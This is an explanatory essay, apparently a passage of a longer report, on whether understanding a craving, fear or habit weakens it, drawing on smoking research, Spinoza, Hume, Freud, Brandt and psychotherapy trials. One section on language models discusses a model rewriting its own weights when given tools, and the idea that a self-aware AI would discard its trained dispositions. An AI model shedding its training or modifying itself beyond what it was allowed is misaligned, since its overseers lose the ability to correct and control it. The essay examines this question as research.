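# Does understanding one's own drives weaken them?

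## What would it mean for understanding to weaken a drive?

Many people believe that a craving, fear or compulsion weakens once the person who has it understands where it came from. This belief underlies much psychotherapy, and people have recently raised it in arguments about artificial intelligence. Psychologists, addiction researchers and philosophers have each examined parts of it, mostly in separate literatures and with different ideas of what "weakening" means.

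A drive here means any standing tendency to want or do something, including habits and values as well as cravings and fears. Understanding may well weaken some drives and not others. It could also weaken a single drive in one sense but not in another.

Suppose a woman who has smoked for fifteen years wants to know why she craves cigarettes. *Smoking & autonomy*, a 2024 paper on tobacco policy, would give her most of the answer. Nicotine from the smoke passes through her lungs into her blood and binds to receptors in her brain. This releases dopamine, a chemical messenger that reinforces whatever she was just doing. After long exposure, the receptors stop responding. When she goes without cigarettes, they become responsive again, and craving and withdrawal set in until the next cigarette brings relief. Nicotine also strengthens the pull of the sights and smells that come with it. According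 to *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, smokers in laboratories keep smoking at similar levels even when their cigarettes contain no nicotine, presumably for the sensations.

She now has a correct explanation of her craving, and a fairly complete one. What might be different the next morning?

### Four things that could change

She might want the cigarette less. A drive's motivational force is how strongly it pushes a person to act when something triggers it, whether or not they act. If her new knowledge reduces that force, then a fact she read about receptors has somehow changed the process that turns the smell of coffee into a wish to smoke. That is a strong claim, and probably what most people mean when they say that understanding sets you free.

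Or she might gain control, wanting the cigarette just as much but finding it easier to refrain. Perhaps it helps her to know that the craving comes from receptors recovering and will pass. Someone who saw her not smoking might conclude that the craving had gone, when she is still waiting for it to end.

Understanding the drive might change whether she endorses it, meaning whether she wants on reflection to keep it and act on it. Suppose she had always thought of cigarettes as her one reliable pleasure, and now sees much of that pleasure as relief from a discomfort that earlier cigarettes created. She might then endorse her craving less, since endorsement is partly a judgement and judgements respond to information. But many smokers stopped endorsing their craving years ago, so the explanation can't reduce their endorsement much further.

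Lastly, she might try to get rid of the craving by buying nicotine patches, calling a quitline, or throwing out the ashtrays. If these steps weaken the urge, her understanding contributed only indirectly, by leading her to take them.

So "understanding weakens drives" is four claims, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others. Smoking statistics give an idea of how much the claims differ. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed a 2022 national survey of American adults. Of the 28.8 million who smoked, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. Most of these people no longer endorsed their drive to smoke, and many had acted on that, but few had freed themselves from it.

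The factors that lead people to try to stop smoking also differ from those that help them succeed. *Predictors of attempts to stop smoking and their success* (2011), a review of eight studies that followed smokers over time, found that motivation to stop strongly predicted whether they tried, but only measures of dependence consistently predicted whether an attempt worked. A similar pattern appears among pregnant smokers, whose reasons for stopping are unusually pressing. In the cohort that *Cognitive and Behavioral Predictors of Quit Attempts and Biochemically-Validated Abstinence During Pregnancy* describes, 85% made an attempt, and once they had, their determination no longer predicted whether they stayed abstinent. People who like smoking try to stop less often than others, but according to *Tobacco smoking*, a 2017 overview, they are no less likely to succeed when they do try. If learning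 about nicotine only changed our smoker's opinion of her habit, then, one would expect her to make more attempts, without much reason to think each one more likely to succeed.

### Three kinds of understanding

One kind of understanding is origin knowledge, which is knowing what caused a drive. The smoker gained this from her evening's reading. Another person might trace a drive to a childhood event, or learn how evolution shaped the fear of snakes.

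She could know all this and still have no idea when she smokes. To know her own pattern, she would have to know that she lights up after coffee, at the bus stop and whenever her sister calls. Learning this takes some observation, because the triggers are often nowhere near a cigarette. *Smokers' Self-Report and Behavioral Reactivity to Combined Personal Smoking Cues* summarises experiments in which the places and people in a smoker's own life set off cravings as strong as those from cigarettes and lighters. Once she knows her triggers, she can avoid some of them, for instance by having her coffee somewhere else, which a lecture on receptors wouldn't help her do.

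Momentary awareness means noticing an urge as it happens, with or without any idea of its cause or usual timing. Mindfulness training tries to cultivate this awareness. *Can Mindfulness Address Maladaptive Eating Behaviors?* gives a common definition of mindfulness as deliberate, non-judgemental attention to the present moment. *Mindfulness for smoking cessation* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes mindfulness-based stop-smoking courses as teaching people to attend to their cravings and low moods. A person could become very good at noticing cravings while holding false beliefs about nicotine.

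In practice, the three are mixed together. Psychotherapists use "insight" to mean a patient's understanding of how past experience, relationship patterns and symptoms connect, which combines origin and pattern. Mindfulness courses usually include some tracking of when cravings occur. Researchers can design studies to separate these components. *A randomized controlled trial of smartphone-based mindfulness training for smoking cessation* sets out a trial in which both groups use a phone app to record their cravings, moods and cigarettes as they occur, but only one group receives mindfulness training. Because everyone self-monitors, any difference between the groups should come from the training.

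### How researchers measure the outcomes

Nobody can observe an urge directly, so most studies ask people to report their own. One scale, which *Associations Between E-Cigarette Type, Frequency of Use, and Quitting Smoking* reproduces, scores a smoker's urges from 0 (none in the past day) to 5 (extremely strong). Other researchers have people mark a point on a line, or use longer questionnaires such as the Penn Alcohol Craving Scale. These reports can be biased, because a smoker who has just heard that understanding her craving will reduce it may report a smaller craving to please the researcher.

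Cue-reactivity tests partly get round this. In a typical version, described in the review *Cue-reactivity targeted smoking cessation intervention in individuals with tobacco use disorder*, the smoker watches and smells a cigarette of her favourite brand being lit, holds it without smoking it, and then puts it out. Researchers record her craving and sometimes also her bodily responses or later smoking. The bodily measures matter because the pull of a cue can differ from what a person consciously wants, an idea neuroscientists develop under the name incentive salience.

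Older studies disagreed about whether such measures predict drug use. *Association of drug cues and craving with drug use and relapse* (Vafaie and Kober, 2022) pooled 237 studies covering nearly 52,000 people and found that stronger cue and craving indicators were associated with about twice the odds of later drug use or relapse. This held for self-reported craving as well as for responses to cues, so the ratings do measure something real.

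Relapse is the outcome that patients and doctors care about most, but it is a poor measure of whether a drive has weakened. A woman who has not smoked for six months may have weaker urges or better control, or she may have moved away from the friends she smoked with. An experiment by Ruscio and colleagues with 44 smokers shows why craving should be measured separately. *Mindfulness, Acceptance and Defusion Strategies in Smokers* reports that people who practised mindfulness for two weeks smoked less than people who practised a sham meditation, but their craving ratings were no lower. That looks like better control with no change in the strength of the urges, though the sample was small and the review advises caution because the groups differed by about four cigarettes a day.

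Symptom scales, the usual outcome measure in psychotherapy research, also combine the strength of a drive with the ability to resist it. The Yale-Brown scale for obsessive-compulsive disorder adds ratings of how much time the obsessions take up and how much distress they cause to ratings of how well the patient can resist them. A patient's total can therefore fall because the obsessions have weakened or because she resists them better.

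Researchers mostly measure endorsement by asking people about it. Perski, Herd and colleagues (2019), in *Perceived addiction to smoking and associations with motivation to stop*, used a seven-point scale on which one option reads "I think I should stop smoking but don't really want to". About one smoker in eight chose it. These people judge that they should stop but still want to smoke, so endorsement is less unified than the word suggests. The top of the scale adds a plan to stop within a month, which is already partway to taking steps.

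### Why a correlation is not enough

Much of the evidence on understanding is a correlation between understanding oneself better and doing better. The same study of English smokers shows how little that correlation can establish. Perski and colleagues asked 12,700 of them whether they were addicted to smoking, which is about the smallest piece of self-understanding a smoker can have.

They reported the results as effect sizes, which measure how large a difference or an association is, not how confident researchers can be that it exists. For yes-or-no outcomes, the effect size is often an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference and 2 means double the odds. For scores on a scale, it is often a difference measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large.

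Smokers who called themselves addicted had two to three times the odds of expressing at least some inclination to stop, and 1.43 times the odds of having tried in the past year. The belief may have pushed them to try, but failing to quit may also have convinced them that they were addicted. Heavy dependence could produce both the belief and the wish to stop. The researchers add that people who think of themselves as addicted may remember their failed attempts better. When they followed up 2,796 of the smokers six months later, they found no clear link between the belief and new attempts (odds ratio 1.17) or success (1.04), although the data could not rule out a moderate effect.

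The same problem arises in therapy. A patient whose depression lifts may understand her past better because she can now bear to think about it, or a good relationship with her therapist may have caused both changes.

The standard way to test whether a treatment causes a change is a randomised trial, which assigns people to the treatment or a comparison by chance, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. If they differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. Understanding is hard to test this way because researchers can randomly choose who receives an explanation but can't control who understands it.

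Researchers running randomized trials often add a mediation analysis, which tests whether the treatment worked through an intermediate change, such as a gain in insight or a fall in craving. Because only the treatment is randomized, the link between the intermediate change and the outcome is still a correlation, and other differences between people may explain it. For example, *Mindfulness-based treatment of addiction* cites a large trial in which a fall in craving statistically accounted for the effect of mindfulness treatment on abstinence from smoking. This suggests that the treatment may well have worked by reducing motivational force, but people whose craving fell could also have differed in other ways that helped them quit.

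### Weights, training and text

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, computes its output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two units in a network, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. A trained disposition is a tendency that this process produces in the model's behaviour, such as declining certain requests.

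After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, and nothing a user types changes them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes features that look like memory, which retrieve stored text, from changes to the model itself.

Text can still change a model's behaviour, sometimes a great deal, while the model has access to it. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave models with fixed weights a store of written lessons from earlier attempts at simulated banking requests. Success rose to 1.6 times the baseline when the models were told only whether they had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when they also received corrections. (All three authors work for a company that makes such memory systems.) A model that reads an accurate account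 of its own training is in something like the smoker's position after her evening's reading. Its behaviour may change while it can read the account, but the weights behind the disposition do not.

There are recent exceptions. TechTalks' *How test-time training allows models to 'learn' long documents* (2026) describes an experimental design, built by researchers at Stanford and Nvidia, that updates its own parameters during use. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave a mid-sized open model access to its weights and the tools to edit and test them. One of its edits made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 unseen mathematics problems, whereas smaller models in the same family made no edit or failed to improve themselves. This is self-modification, an agent's deliberate change to itself, and the model needed access and tools for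 it as well as information.

The human evidence is relevant to the claim that an AI able to reflect on itself would discard its trained dispositions once it understood that they came from training.

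## Why have philosophers and psychoanalysts thought that understanding frees us?

The idea that people can free themselves from a drive by understanding it is much older than psychotherapy. Its most famous defence is a proof in the *Ethics* (1677) by the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza. He wrote the book like a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions, so readers can see exactly what the conclusion depends on.

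### Spinoza's proof

Spinoza uses the word "affect", which older translations render as "emotion", for a feeling that raises or lowers a person's power to act. Love, fear and desire are affects. An affect is a passion if something outside the person is part of its cause, and an action if it follows entirely from the person's own nature. He also describes a passion as a confused idea, because the person who has it understands only part of its cause.

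In Part 5 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza argues in proposition 3 that a passion stops being a passion as soon as we form a clear and distinct idea of it. He reasons that a passion is a confused idea, and that an affect and our idea of it differ only in how we consider them. Making the idea clear therefore makes the affect clear, and a clear affect is not a passion. Proposition 4 extends this to every affect. Each one corresponds to some state of the body, all bodies share certain properties, and Spinoza thinks we cannot conceive of those properties incorrectly. We can therefore understand any affect at least in part.

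It is less obvious what he thinks happens to the drive. In a corollary to proposition 3, he says that the better we know an affect, the more it comes under our control. He goes further in the note to proposition 4, where he says that understanding will destroy love and hatred. But in the same note he describes a desire that survives. He thinks everyone wants other people to live as they do. This desire is a passion called ambition in someone who doesn't reason, and a virtue in someone who does. Here understanding seems to turn the drive into one its owner could endorse, without making it weaker.

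Spinoza advises detaching a feeling from the thought of its apparent external cause and attaching it to true thoughts instead. For example, a woman who hates her former boss would stop going over what he did and think about how such hatred arises. In Proposition 6, he recommends seeing events as necessary, which is closer to knowing where a drive came from. He observes that grief over a loss eases once the person sees that nothing could have prevented it. Similarly, he says, nobody pities babies for being unable to talk, because all babies are like that.

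### Only a stronger feeling defeats a feeling

Part 4 of the same book makes the proof harder to accept. In proposition 7, Spinoza holds that only a contrary and stronger affect can restrain or destroy an affect. In proposition 14, he applies this to knowledge, arguing that knowing what is good or bad for us can restrain an affect only by being an affect itself, not by being true.

Spinoza illustrates the point with the sun, which looks about two hundred feet away. Learning the real distance corrects an astronomer's mistake, but the sun still looks just as near to her, because the appearance comes from the way the sun affects her body. Spinoza says that fear ends when a stronger idea pushes out the expectation of disaster, whether or not the stronger idea is true. A man who wrongly expects a disaster stops being afraid when he hears the truth, but a comforting lie would also calm a man who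 is right to expect one.

The two parts are consistent if understanding brings a strong feeling with it. Spinoza thinks it does, because understanding increases the mind's power and he defines joy as such an increase. On this reading, understanding overcomes a passion only if the feeling it brings is stronger than the passion. This is much weaker than proposition 3, according to which the passion ends as soon as the idea is clear.

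Spinoza expects reason to lose often. Desires for a future good give way easily to desires for a present pleasure, and he quotes Ovid's line about seeing the better path and following the worse. He is more hopeful about the long run, since reason concerns features of the world that are always present, while a passion for something absent tends to fade unless something revives it. Until our understanding is complete, he advises us to practise as well, by memorising rules of conduct and rehearsing how to apply them. Someone who has often imagined answering an insult with generosity will still struggle somewhat when the insult comes, but she will get over her anger sooner.

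### Bennett's objections and some replies

The most influential criticism of this part of the *Ethics* comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's 1984 book on Spinoza. In *Bennett on Spinoza's Philosophical Psychotherapy*, Koistinen quotes Bennett's main objections and tries to answer them.

Bennett argues against proposition 3 that whether an affect is a passion depends on what caused it, and nobody can change the cause of something that has already happened. He compares it to trying to become royal by changing who one's parents were. Koistinen replies that what started a belief may differ from what sustains it. For example, Jones first believes a theorem because Smith told him. Later he no longer trusts Smith on geometry, but he still believes the theorem because he can prove it himself. What sustains an affect might change in the same way. Lin (2010), in *The Power of Reason in Spinoza*,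 thinks this reply fails by Spinoza's own standards, because an outside cause would still be partly responsible for the idea's existence. Lin seems right about the text, but Koistinen's distinction is useful as psychology, because a person who wants to be rid of a fear needs to change whatever sustains it now, which may not be what started it.

Bennett also doubts the advice about necessity. Spinoza supposes that if I hate Peter for making me miserable, I will hate him less once I see that he was only one of many causes. Bennett answers that hatred doesn't come in a fixed quantity. If I learn that Paul helped Peter burn down my house, I may hate Paul as well without hating Peter any less. Koistinen concedes most of this, although he thinks my anger at a man for stealing apples might shrink if I learned that he was one of a hundred thieves who took an apple each.

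Bennett objects that detaching a feeling from the thought of its cause can leave the misery intact. If I stop thinking of Peter as the cause, I no longer hate him, but I may hurt just as much. Lin accepts this but thinks Spinoza's remedy still does some good, because a person who hates tries to do harm and provokes harm in return, whereas a person who is merely sad does not.

Marshall, in *Spinoza on Destroying Passions with Reason*, offers the most sympathetic defence. In his example, someone at a romantic dinner notices how well her feelings illustrate Spinoza's propositions about love, decides to use them in her next lecture, and loses the mood. Marshall argues that thinking in general terms is enjoyable and takes up attention, which leaves little room for the feeling. This kind of thinking is also easier for her to start than geometry, because the feeling supplies the topic. He believes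 that, with practice, the method would also work on fear, hatred and the flashbacks that follow an assault, though not for someone running for her life.

This is plausible, but the evidence is an imagined dinner that readers are supposed to recognise. The example concerns a feeling that disappears while the person is thinking about it, and leaves open whether she loves the man any less the next morning. Marshall himself points out, when discussing a rival reading, that paying attention to a feeling can also strengthen it, as when a tightrope walker who dwells on her fear of falling becomes more afraid.

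### Hume's fruit

The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that reasoning could fight a passion at all. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he says that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds causes and effects. Neither moves anyone who doesn't already want something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and we care about causes and effects only if we already care about one or the other.

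He then argues that only an opposing impulse can resist an impulse. If reasoning could supply one, it could also make us act by itself, and he thinks he has just ruled that out. He adds that a passion doesn't represent anything. My anger doesn't describe the world any more than my thirst or my height does, so no truth can contradict it.

Hume allows two exceptions. We may choose a means that won't achieve our end, and we stop wanting the means when we find out. A passion may also rest on a false belief. I want a piece of fruit because I think it will taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Hume expects the desire to end with the belief, without a struggle.

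Hume thinks that people who seem to master their passions by reason are acting on another desire. Some desires, such as love of life or kindness to children, are so calm that we hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. If the smoker from the previous section puts out a cigarette for her children's sake, she has acted on a calm desire instead of a violent one. She has controlled her craving, but it may be as strong as before.

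Hume and Spinoza agree that only something with force of its own can overcome a feeling, unless the feeling depends on a belief. They disagree about whether understanding has this force. Spinoza holds that understanding a truth is a joyful activity that can outweigh a passion. Hume says that reasoning rarely gives us pleasure or uneasiness, except in a few rarefied studies.

### Drives that rest on a belief and drives that don't

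Hume's fruit example suggests a distinction between two kinds of drive. A drive is belief-dependent if something the person believes sustains it, and belief-independent if it would persist whatever she believed. Information should weaken a belief-dependent drive when it removes the sustaining belief, but it should do little directly to a belief-independent one, however accurate or interesting it is.

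Lin gives an example of each. A woman is depressed partly because she thinks nobody at work likes her, and her only evidence is that one colleague doesn't. If she sees how weak this evidence is, she may give up the belief and feel better. Lin's other example is his own love of sensual pleasure. He guesses that it would stay just as strong if he learned in detail how natural selection had produced it, and most people would probably guess the same about themselves.

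Many drives will depend only partly on beliefs. Our smoker may want a cigarette before an interview because she believes it will calm her nerves, and she might want it less if she came to see her nervousness as a symptom of withdrawal. The smell of coffee may also make her want a cigarette, without any belief of that kind. Learning how nicotine works could then weaken part of her craving and leave the rest.

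The distinction also clarifies when origin knowledge should matter. Knowing where a drive came from will weaken it only if that knowledge undermines a belief the drive needs. Suppose a man dislikes his neighbour because of a story his sister told him, and he then discovers that she made it up. The origin of his dislike is also his evidence for it, so learning the origin takes the evidence away. A hiker who learns that evolution gave people a fear of snakes has found out nothing about whether the snake in front of her is venomous. (Whether an origin can discredit a value, which may not rest on any factual belief, is a separate philosophical argument.)

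The reasoning is circular if we call a drive belief-dependent only after information has weakened it, because then the prediction can't fail. Researchers would need to identify the belief first, perhaps by asking people what they expect to happen, then change it and see whether the drive changes too. If the drive does depend on the belief, a convincing falsehood, like Spinoza's comforting lie, should weaken the drive as much as the truth does.

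A drive might also begin with a belief and outlast it. Someone who took up running because she thought it would cure her asthma may go on wanting to run long after she learns that it won't. Hume's fruit is an easy case because the desire is new and nothing else supports it.

### Freud changes his mind about what a patient needs

Freud's early work seems to give understanding more power than Hume would allow. In *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), Freud and Josef Breuer, another Viennese doctor, argued that hysterical symptoms, such as paralyses and tics for which doctors could find no physical cause, came from distressing memories that the patient could not consciously recall. They reported that a symptom disappeared for good when the patient recovered the memory, felt the accompanying emotion again, and put it into words. Freud later credited the procedure to Breuer, who first used it on a young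 woman between 1880 and 1882.

Breuer's patient Anna O. had been unable to drink water from a glass for weeks. Under hypnosis she remembered, with great disgust, seeing a companion's dog drink from one, then asked for water and drank it. She doesn't seem to have held any false belief about glasses, so Hume's exception would not explain her recovery. Breuer and Freud thought the emotion had never found an outlet and was sustaining the symptom. They said that recalling the event without the emotion almost never helped. So even in 1895, knowing a symptom's origin mattered in their theory mainly as a way to reach the feeling.

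Cases like this are weak evidence. Breuer and Freud had no comparison patients and were reporting their own successes, and historians later found that Anna O. entered a sanatorium soon after Breuer's treatment ended.

By 1910 Freud was warning other doctors against just telling patients the cause of their trouble, in a short paper on "wild" psychoanalysis that appears among the papers on technique in his *Collected Papers*. A young doctor had told a woman that her anxiety came from a lack of sexual satisfaction, and she had become more anxious. Freud thought the doctor had the theory wrong, but he also objected to the method. He argued that if patients merely lacked information, lectures and books would cure them, but that these help a neurosis about as much as handing out menus helps hunger in a famine. In his view, the patient doesn't know the cause because something in her resists knowing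 it, and the illness lasts as long as the resistance does. He thought the doctor should wait to tell her until she had come close to the repressed material through her own efforts and was attached enough to him not to break off the treatment.

Four years later, in "Remembering, Repeating and Working-Through", Freud told analysts who had pointed out a patient's resistance and seen no change that naming a resistance seldom ends it. Patients tend to repeat what they can't remember, for instance by being as defiant towards the analyst as they once were towards their parents. They need time to meet the resistance again and again in treatment until they know it from experience, a process he called working through.

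Over two decades, Freud went from describing a cure that might take one vivid session to one that might take months or years. The later view fits the common experience of knowing exactly why one does something and doing it anyway. It is also much harder to refute, because if a patient understands her compulsion and still has it, her analyst can always say she hasn't worked it through yet. Modern trials try to avoid this problem by measuring patients' insight separately from their symptoms.

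### Brandt's test for desires

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what a person would desire after facing the facts. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, describes his procedure for finding this out. Brandt called it cognitive psychotherapy, though it isn't the treatment therapists know by a similar name. The person repeatedly calls relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the appropriate time. Nobody may influence her through prestige, praise, blame or rewards, or by putting her into a relaxed state. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

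Brandt applies the test to intrinsic desires and aversions, which concern things people want or avoid for their own sake. This makes his claim bolder than Hume's. Someone naturally stops wanting a medicine when she learns that it doesn't work, but Brandt thinks facts can also gradually weaken desires that don't depend on a thing's usefulness.

Brandt takes his mechanism from the psychology of learning. Suppose a child's parents punish him whenever he plays, and he grows into a man who dislikes games and holidays. He may already know that nobody will punish him now, but if he brings this vividly to mind each time he starts to feel uneasy on a beach, the link between play and punishment should gradually weaken. Psychologists call this extinction, the decline of a learned response when its trigger recurs without the expected result. The man's aversion is then irrational in Brandt's sense, because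 this procedure would remove it.

Brandt accepted that his view counts some desires as rational because they formed so early and so firmly that no amount of reflection will shift them. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, or an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job, would then have a rational desire. He suggests instead dividing desires into those that facts would weaken, those they would create or strengthen, and those they would not affect. The last group looks much like the belief-independent drives described above, and putting the alcoholic's craving there seems more sensible than calling it rational.

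It also matters why a desire survives. Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* contrasts two readings of Brandt's test. On the first, surviving is enough for a desire to count as rational, whatever the reason it survived. On the second, a desire survives because the person sees that it is rational. The first reading concerns motivational force, and an experiment could in principle settle whether a desire passes. The second is closer to endorsement, but it assumes the standard of rationality that Brandt was trying to define.

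David Velleman raised a problem about vividness in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988). A person can learn the same fact in many forms, and the form can affect what she wants. A smoker might read a table of death rates, watch a film of lung surgery or listen to a dying man talk about his daughter. All three may be accurate, but they could leave her with cravings of different strengths, and the facts don't determine which version is ideally vivid. If she still wants to smoke after reading the table but not after watching the film, Brandt's test gives no clear answer.

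Perhaps Brandt's best reply is to call a desire irrational if it fades under every accurate presentation and rational if it survives them all, and to accept that the test doesn't settle the cases in between. His definition would no longer classify every desire, but he would keep a claim that psychologists can test. He was already willing to tie the definition to what really happens to people. In a passage that Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes, he says that a desire is irrational only so far as repetition "would actually diminish it". Piper answers that "would" still describes an imagined case, since hardly anyone goes through the procedure. That is true of the definition, but a researcher could put people through the procedure and measure their desires before and after.

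The procedure requires much more than knowledge, though. The man on the beach knew the relevant fact before he started, so if his aversion fades, it is because he rehearsed the fact at the right moments. Vivid rehearsal also stirs feelings, so a smoker who pictures diseased lungs whenever she reaches for a cigarette may be learning to associate smoking with disgust. To find out whether the information matters, one would have to compare her with a smoker who rehearsed something equally vivid but false.

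### What each view predicts

Suppose a man has been afraid of dogs for as long as he can remember, and his aunt tells him that a dog bit him when he was three. Will he be less afraid?

Spinoza would expect little from hearing the story, because he ranks hearsay as the lowest kind of knowledge. But if the man came to understand how a single injury can make someone fear everything that resembles its cause, his fear should weaken as his understanding grew. Proposition 3 implies that understanding should weaken any fear in this way, and that a false explanation should not. The propositions in Part 4 imply that the man's fear should weaken only if his interest in the explanation is stronger than the fear.

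On Hume's account, whether his aunt's story reduces the man's fear depends on what he believes about dogs. If he thinks that most of them bite, and the story makes him realise that he has been generalising from one animal, his fear should drop at once. A persuasive lie about how gentle dogs are would work equally well. If he already believes that his neighbour's old spaniel is harmless and is afraid of it anyway, the story should make no difference.

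In 1895, Freud would have predicted that the aunt's account would do nothing by itself, but that the man's fear would disappear, possibly in a single session, if he remembered the bite and felt the terror again. By 1914, Freud would have expected slow improvement over many sessions, and only if the man repeatedly encountered his own resistance while with someone he trusted.

Brandt would have him remind himself how old and friendly the spaniel is every time he meets it. The fear should fade gradually, and more with fifty repetitions than with five. Remembering the bite would help only if it made the difference between the dog that bit him and the spaniel more vivid. Any fear that remained would be rational by Brandt's definition.

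## Does insight in psychotherapy reduce symptoms?

Patients in psychotherapy usually spend months working towards insight into how their past, relationships and symptoms fit together, rather than learning a single fact about something like a dog bite. For decades, researchers have rated this insight and compared it with how well the patients do.

### How closely insight and improvement go together

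Jennissen, Huber and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy*, carried out the first meta-analysis of these comparisons. They defined insight in much the same way. (Psychiatrists also say that a patient with psychosis has insight when he recognises that he is ill. That is a different thing, and according to *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia*, a 2026 review, patients who have more of it tend to be slightly more depressed.)

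The meta-analysis drew on 22 studies, chosen after screening nearly 13,000 abstracts, with 1,112 patients in total. One study reported two treatment groups separately, so there were 23 correlations between insight and outcome. Their average was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.40. Twelve of the treatments were psychodynamic, meaning that they developed from psychoanalysis and try to make patients aware of hidden conflicts. The others included counselling and cognitive-behavioural therapy, which works mainly on a patient's current thoughts and habits.

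A correlation of 0 would mean that insight and outcome were unrelated, and a correlation of 1 that one predicted the other perfectly. Squaring 0.31 gives about 0.10, so differences in insight statistically account for about a tenth of the differences in how patients fared. With a correlation of this size, about 60% of the more insightful half of patients would do better than the typical patient, compared with 40% of the less insightful half. The link is modest, but few things about therapy predict its outcome much better.

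The results also varied a good deal between studies. Eleven of the 23 effects were not statistically significant. Small samples explain some of this, since one study had only 12 patients, but Jennissen and colleagues estimate that the true correlation also differs between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.59 in psychodynamic treatments and from −0.08 to 0.34 in cognitive-behavioural ones, but they had too few studies to test whether it depends on the type of treatment. Missing unpublished studies don't seem to have inflated the average, because the usual correction for them raised it slightly, to 0.35.

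The way researchers collected the ratings is a bigger worry. Five of the 23 effects compare insight with outcome in the same session. After a good session, a patient may report both that she understands herself better and that she feels better, but neither report is strong evidence of how she will be next month. In some studies, the same person rated both insight and outcome. A therapist who believes that insight cures people may see more improvement in the patients he finds insightful, and this alone could produce a correlation. None of the studies had a preregistered protocol, a public plan that stops researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results, and none reported precautions such as keeping insight raters unaware of how patients were doing.

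Nine of the effects are more informative because they compare the change in a patient's insight with the change in her condition. Even these can't show which change caused the other. In *Insight Into Insight in Psychotherapy* (2018), an editorial published with the meta-analysis, the psychiatrist Per Høglend called the findings preliminary support for insight, but warned that insight could be a result of feeling better or a stand-in for some other process.

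### An experiment with one technique

Researchers can't randomly assign insight, so Høglend and his colleagues randomly assigned transference work, a technique therapists use to produce it. In transference work, the therapist and patient explore how the patient feels about and behaves towards the therapist. Psychodynamic therapists expect patients to relate to them as they usually relate to other people, which lets both of them examine these patterns as they occur in the session.

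In *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy*, Høglend (2014) gives the example of a patient who tells her therapist that she cut short a phone call from her mother and felt terrible afterwards. The therapist asks what she imagines he feels about her now, and she says he must think she is selfish. He reminds her that she finds it hard to refuse her colleagues and parents anything because she fears rejection or punishment. Then he points out that she has just got him to move their next appointment.

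The First Experimental Study of Transference Work (FEST) gave 100 Norwegian outpatients a year of weekly psychodynamic therapy. Most had depression, anxiety, a personality disorder or serious trouble in their relationships. Therapists used a low to moderate amount of transference work with one group. With the other group, the same therapists avoided it and discussed the patients' relationships outside therapy instead. Raters listened to more than 450 sessions and confirmed that the treatments differed only in this respect.

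On average, transference work made no difference, but it helped patients with a history of poor relationships, meaning those who had tended to be dependent or controlling and had never had a mature relationship. At the end of treatment, they functioned about half a standard deviation better than similar patients who had not received it. Three years later, the gap was 0.37 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant on its own. Among the 46 patients with a personality disorder, 17 of the 23 who received transference work no longer met the criteria for one afterwards, compared with 10 of the 23 who did not receive it.

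The researchers had predicted the opposite, that patients with better relationships would gain the most. A surprising result in a subgroup of 44 people is more likely than most to be a fluke. The benefit appeared in clinicians' ratings but not in patients' own reports of their problems with other people.

Johansson and colleagues (2010) then ran a mediation analysis on the same trial to see whether insight could explain the benefit. Høglend reports that patients with poor relationships gained more insight if they received transference work, and that this gain statistically accounted for their later improvement. FEST therefore links a randomly assigned technique to a rise in insight, and that rise to a better outcome, whereas a correlation between insight and outcome would show only the second link. Høglend is cautious about that second link because the technique may have changed something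 else that tends to rise with insight.

If his interpretation is right, insight helps some people get on better with others. Whether it relieves symptoms is less clear. In the randomised trials he reviews, treatments that use transference work reduce symptoms about as much as other therapies, and their advantage is mostly in relationships and personality. Relationship scores could also improve for more than one reason. A man who used to cling to his friends may feel less need to cling, or he may feel the same need but stop himself from phoning.

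FEST also provides little evidence about the effect of knowing where a drive came from, because transference work mostly concerns what the patient is doing now. Therapists can link the patient's behaviour in the session to her childhood with her parents, but Høglend finds that they seldom did so in the studies that counted these links. In four early studies of 21 to 25 patients each, patients who heard more of these links did better, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.57. But the researchers had computed a great many correlations, so some were bound to be high by chance. In a later study of a therapy for severe chronic depression, 40 therapists reported how much they had emphasised each of five things, including the developmental origins of the patient's symptoms. Only emphasis on the patient-therapist relationship predicted a better outcome. Therapists' own reports are rough evidence,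 but this is one of the few studies that compare emphasis on origins with emphasis on other topics.

### A second trial, with teenagers

*The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)* (Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with depressed Norwegians aged 16 to 18. The study offered them 28 sessions of psychoanalytic therapy, and they attended about 18 on average. Thirty-nine received transference work and 30 did not.

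The primary outcome was a clinician-rated scale covering family relationships, friendships, tolerance for feelings, insight and problem solving. Both groups improved a great deal on it, and the difference between them was not significant during treatment or in the following year. Since insight is one of the five things the scale measures, a technique that greatly increased insight should have produced some difference between the groups' scores.

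Depression followed a different course. The two groups were about equally depressed when treatment ended, but a year later the teenagers who had received transference work averaged 8.4 on a depression questionnaire, compared with 14.8 in the other group. On a scale that clinicians completed, they averaged 7.1, compared with 12.3. Ulberg and colleagues found that depression fell significantly faster on both measures in the transference group between week 12 and the one-year follow-up.

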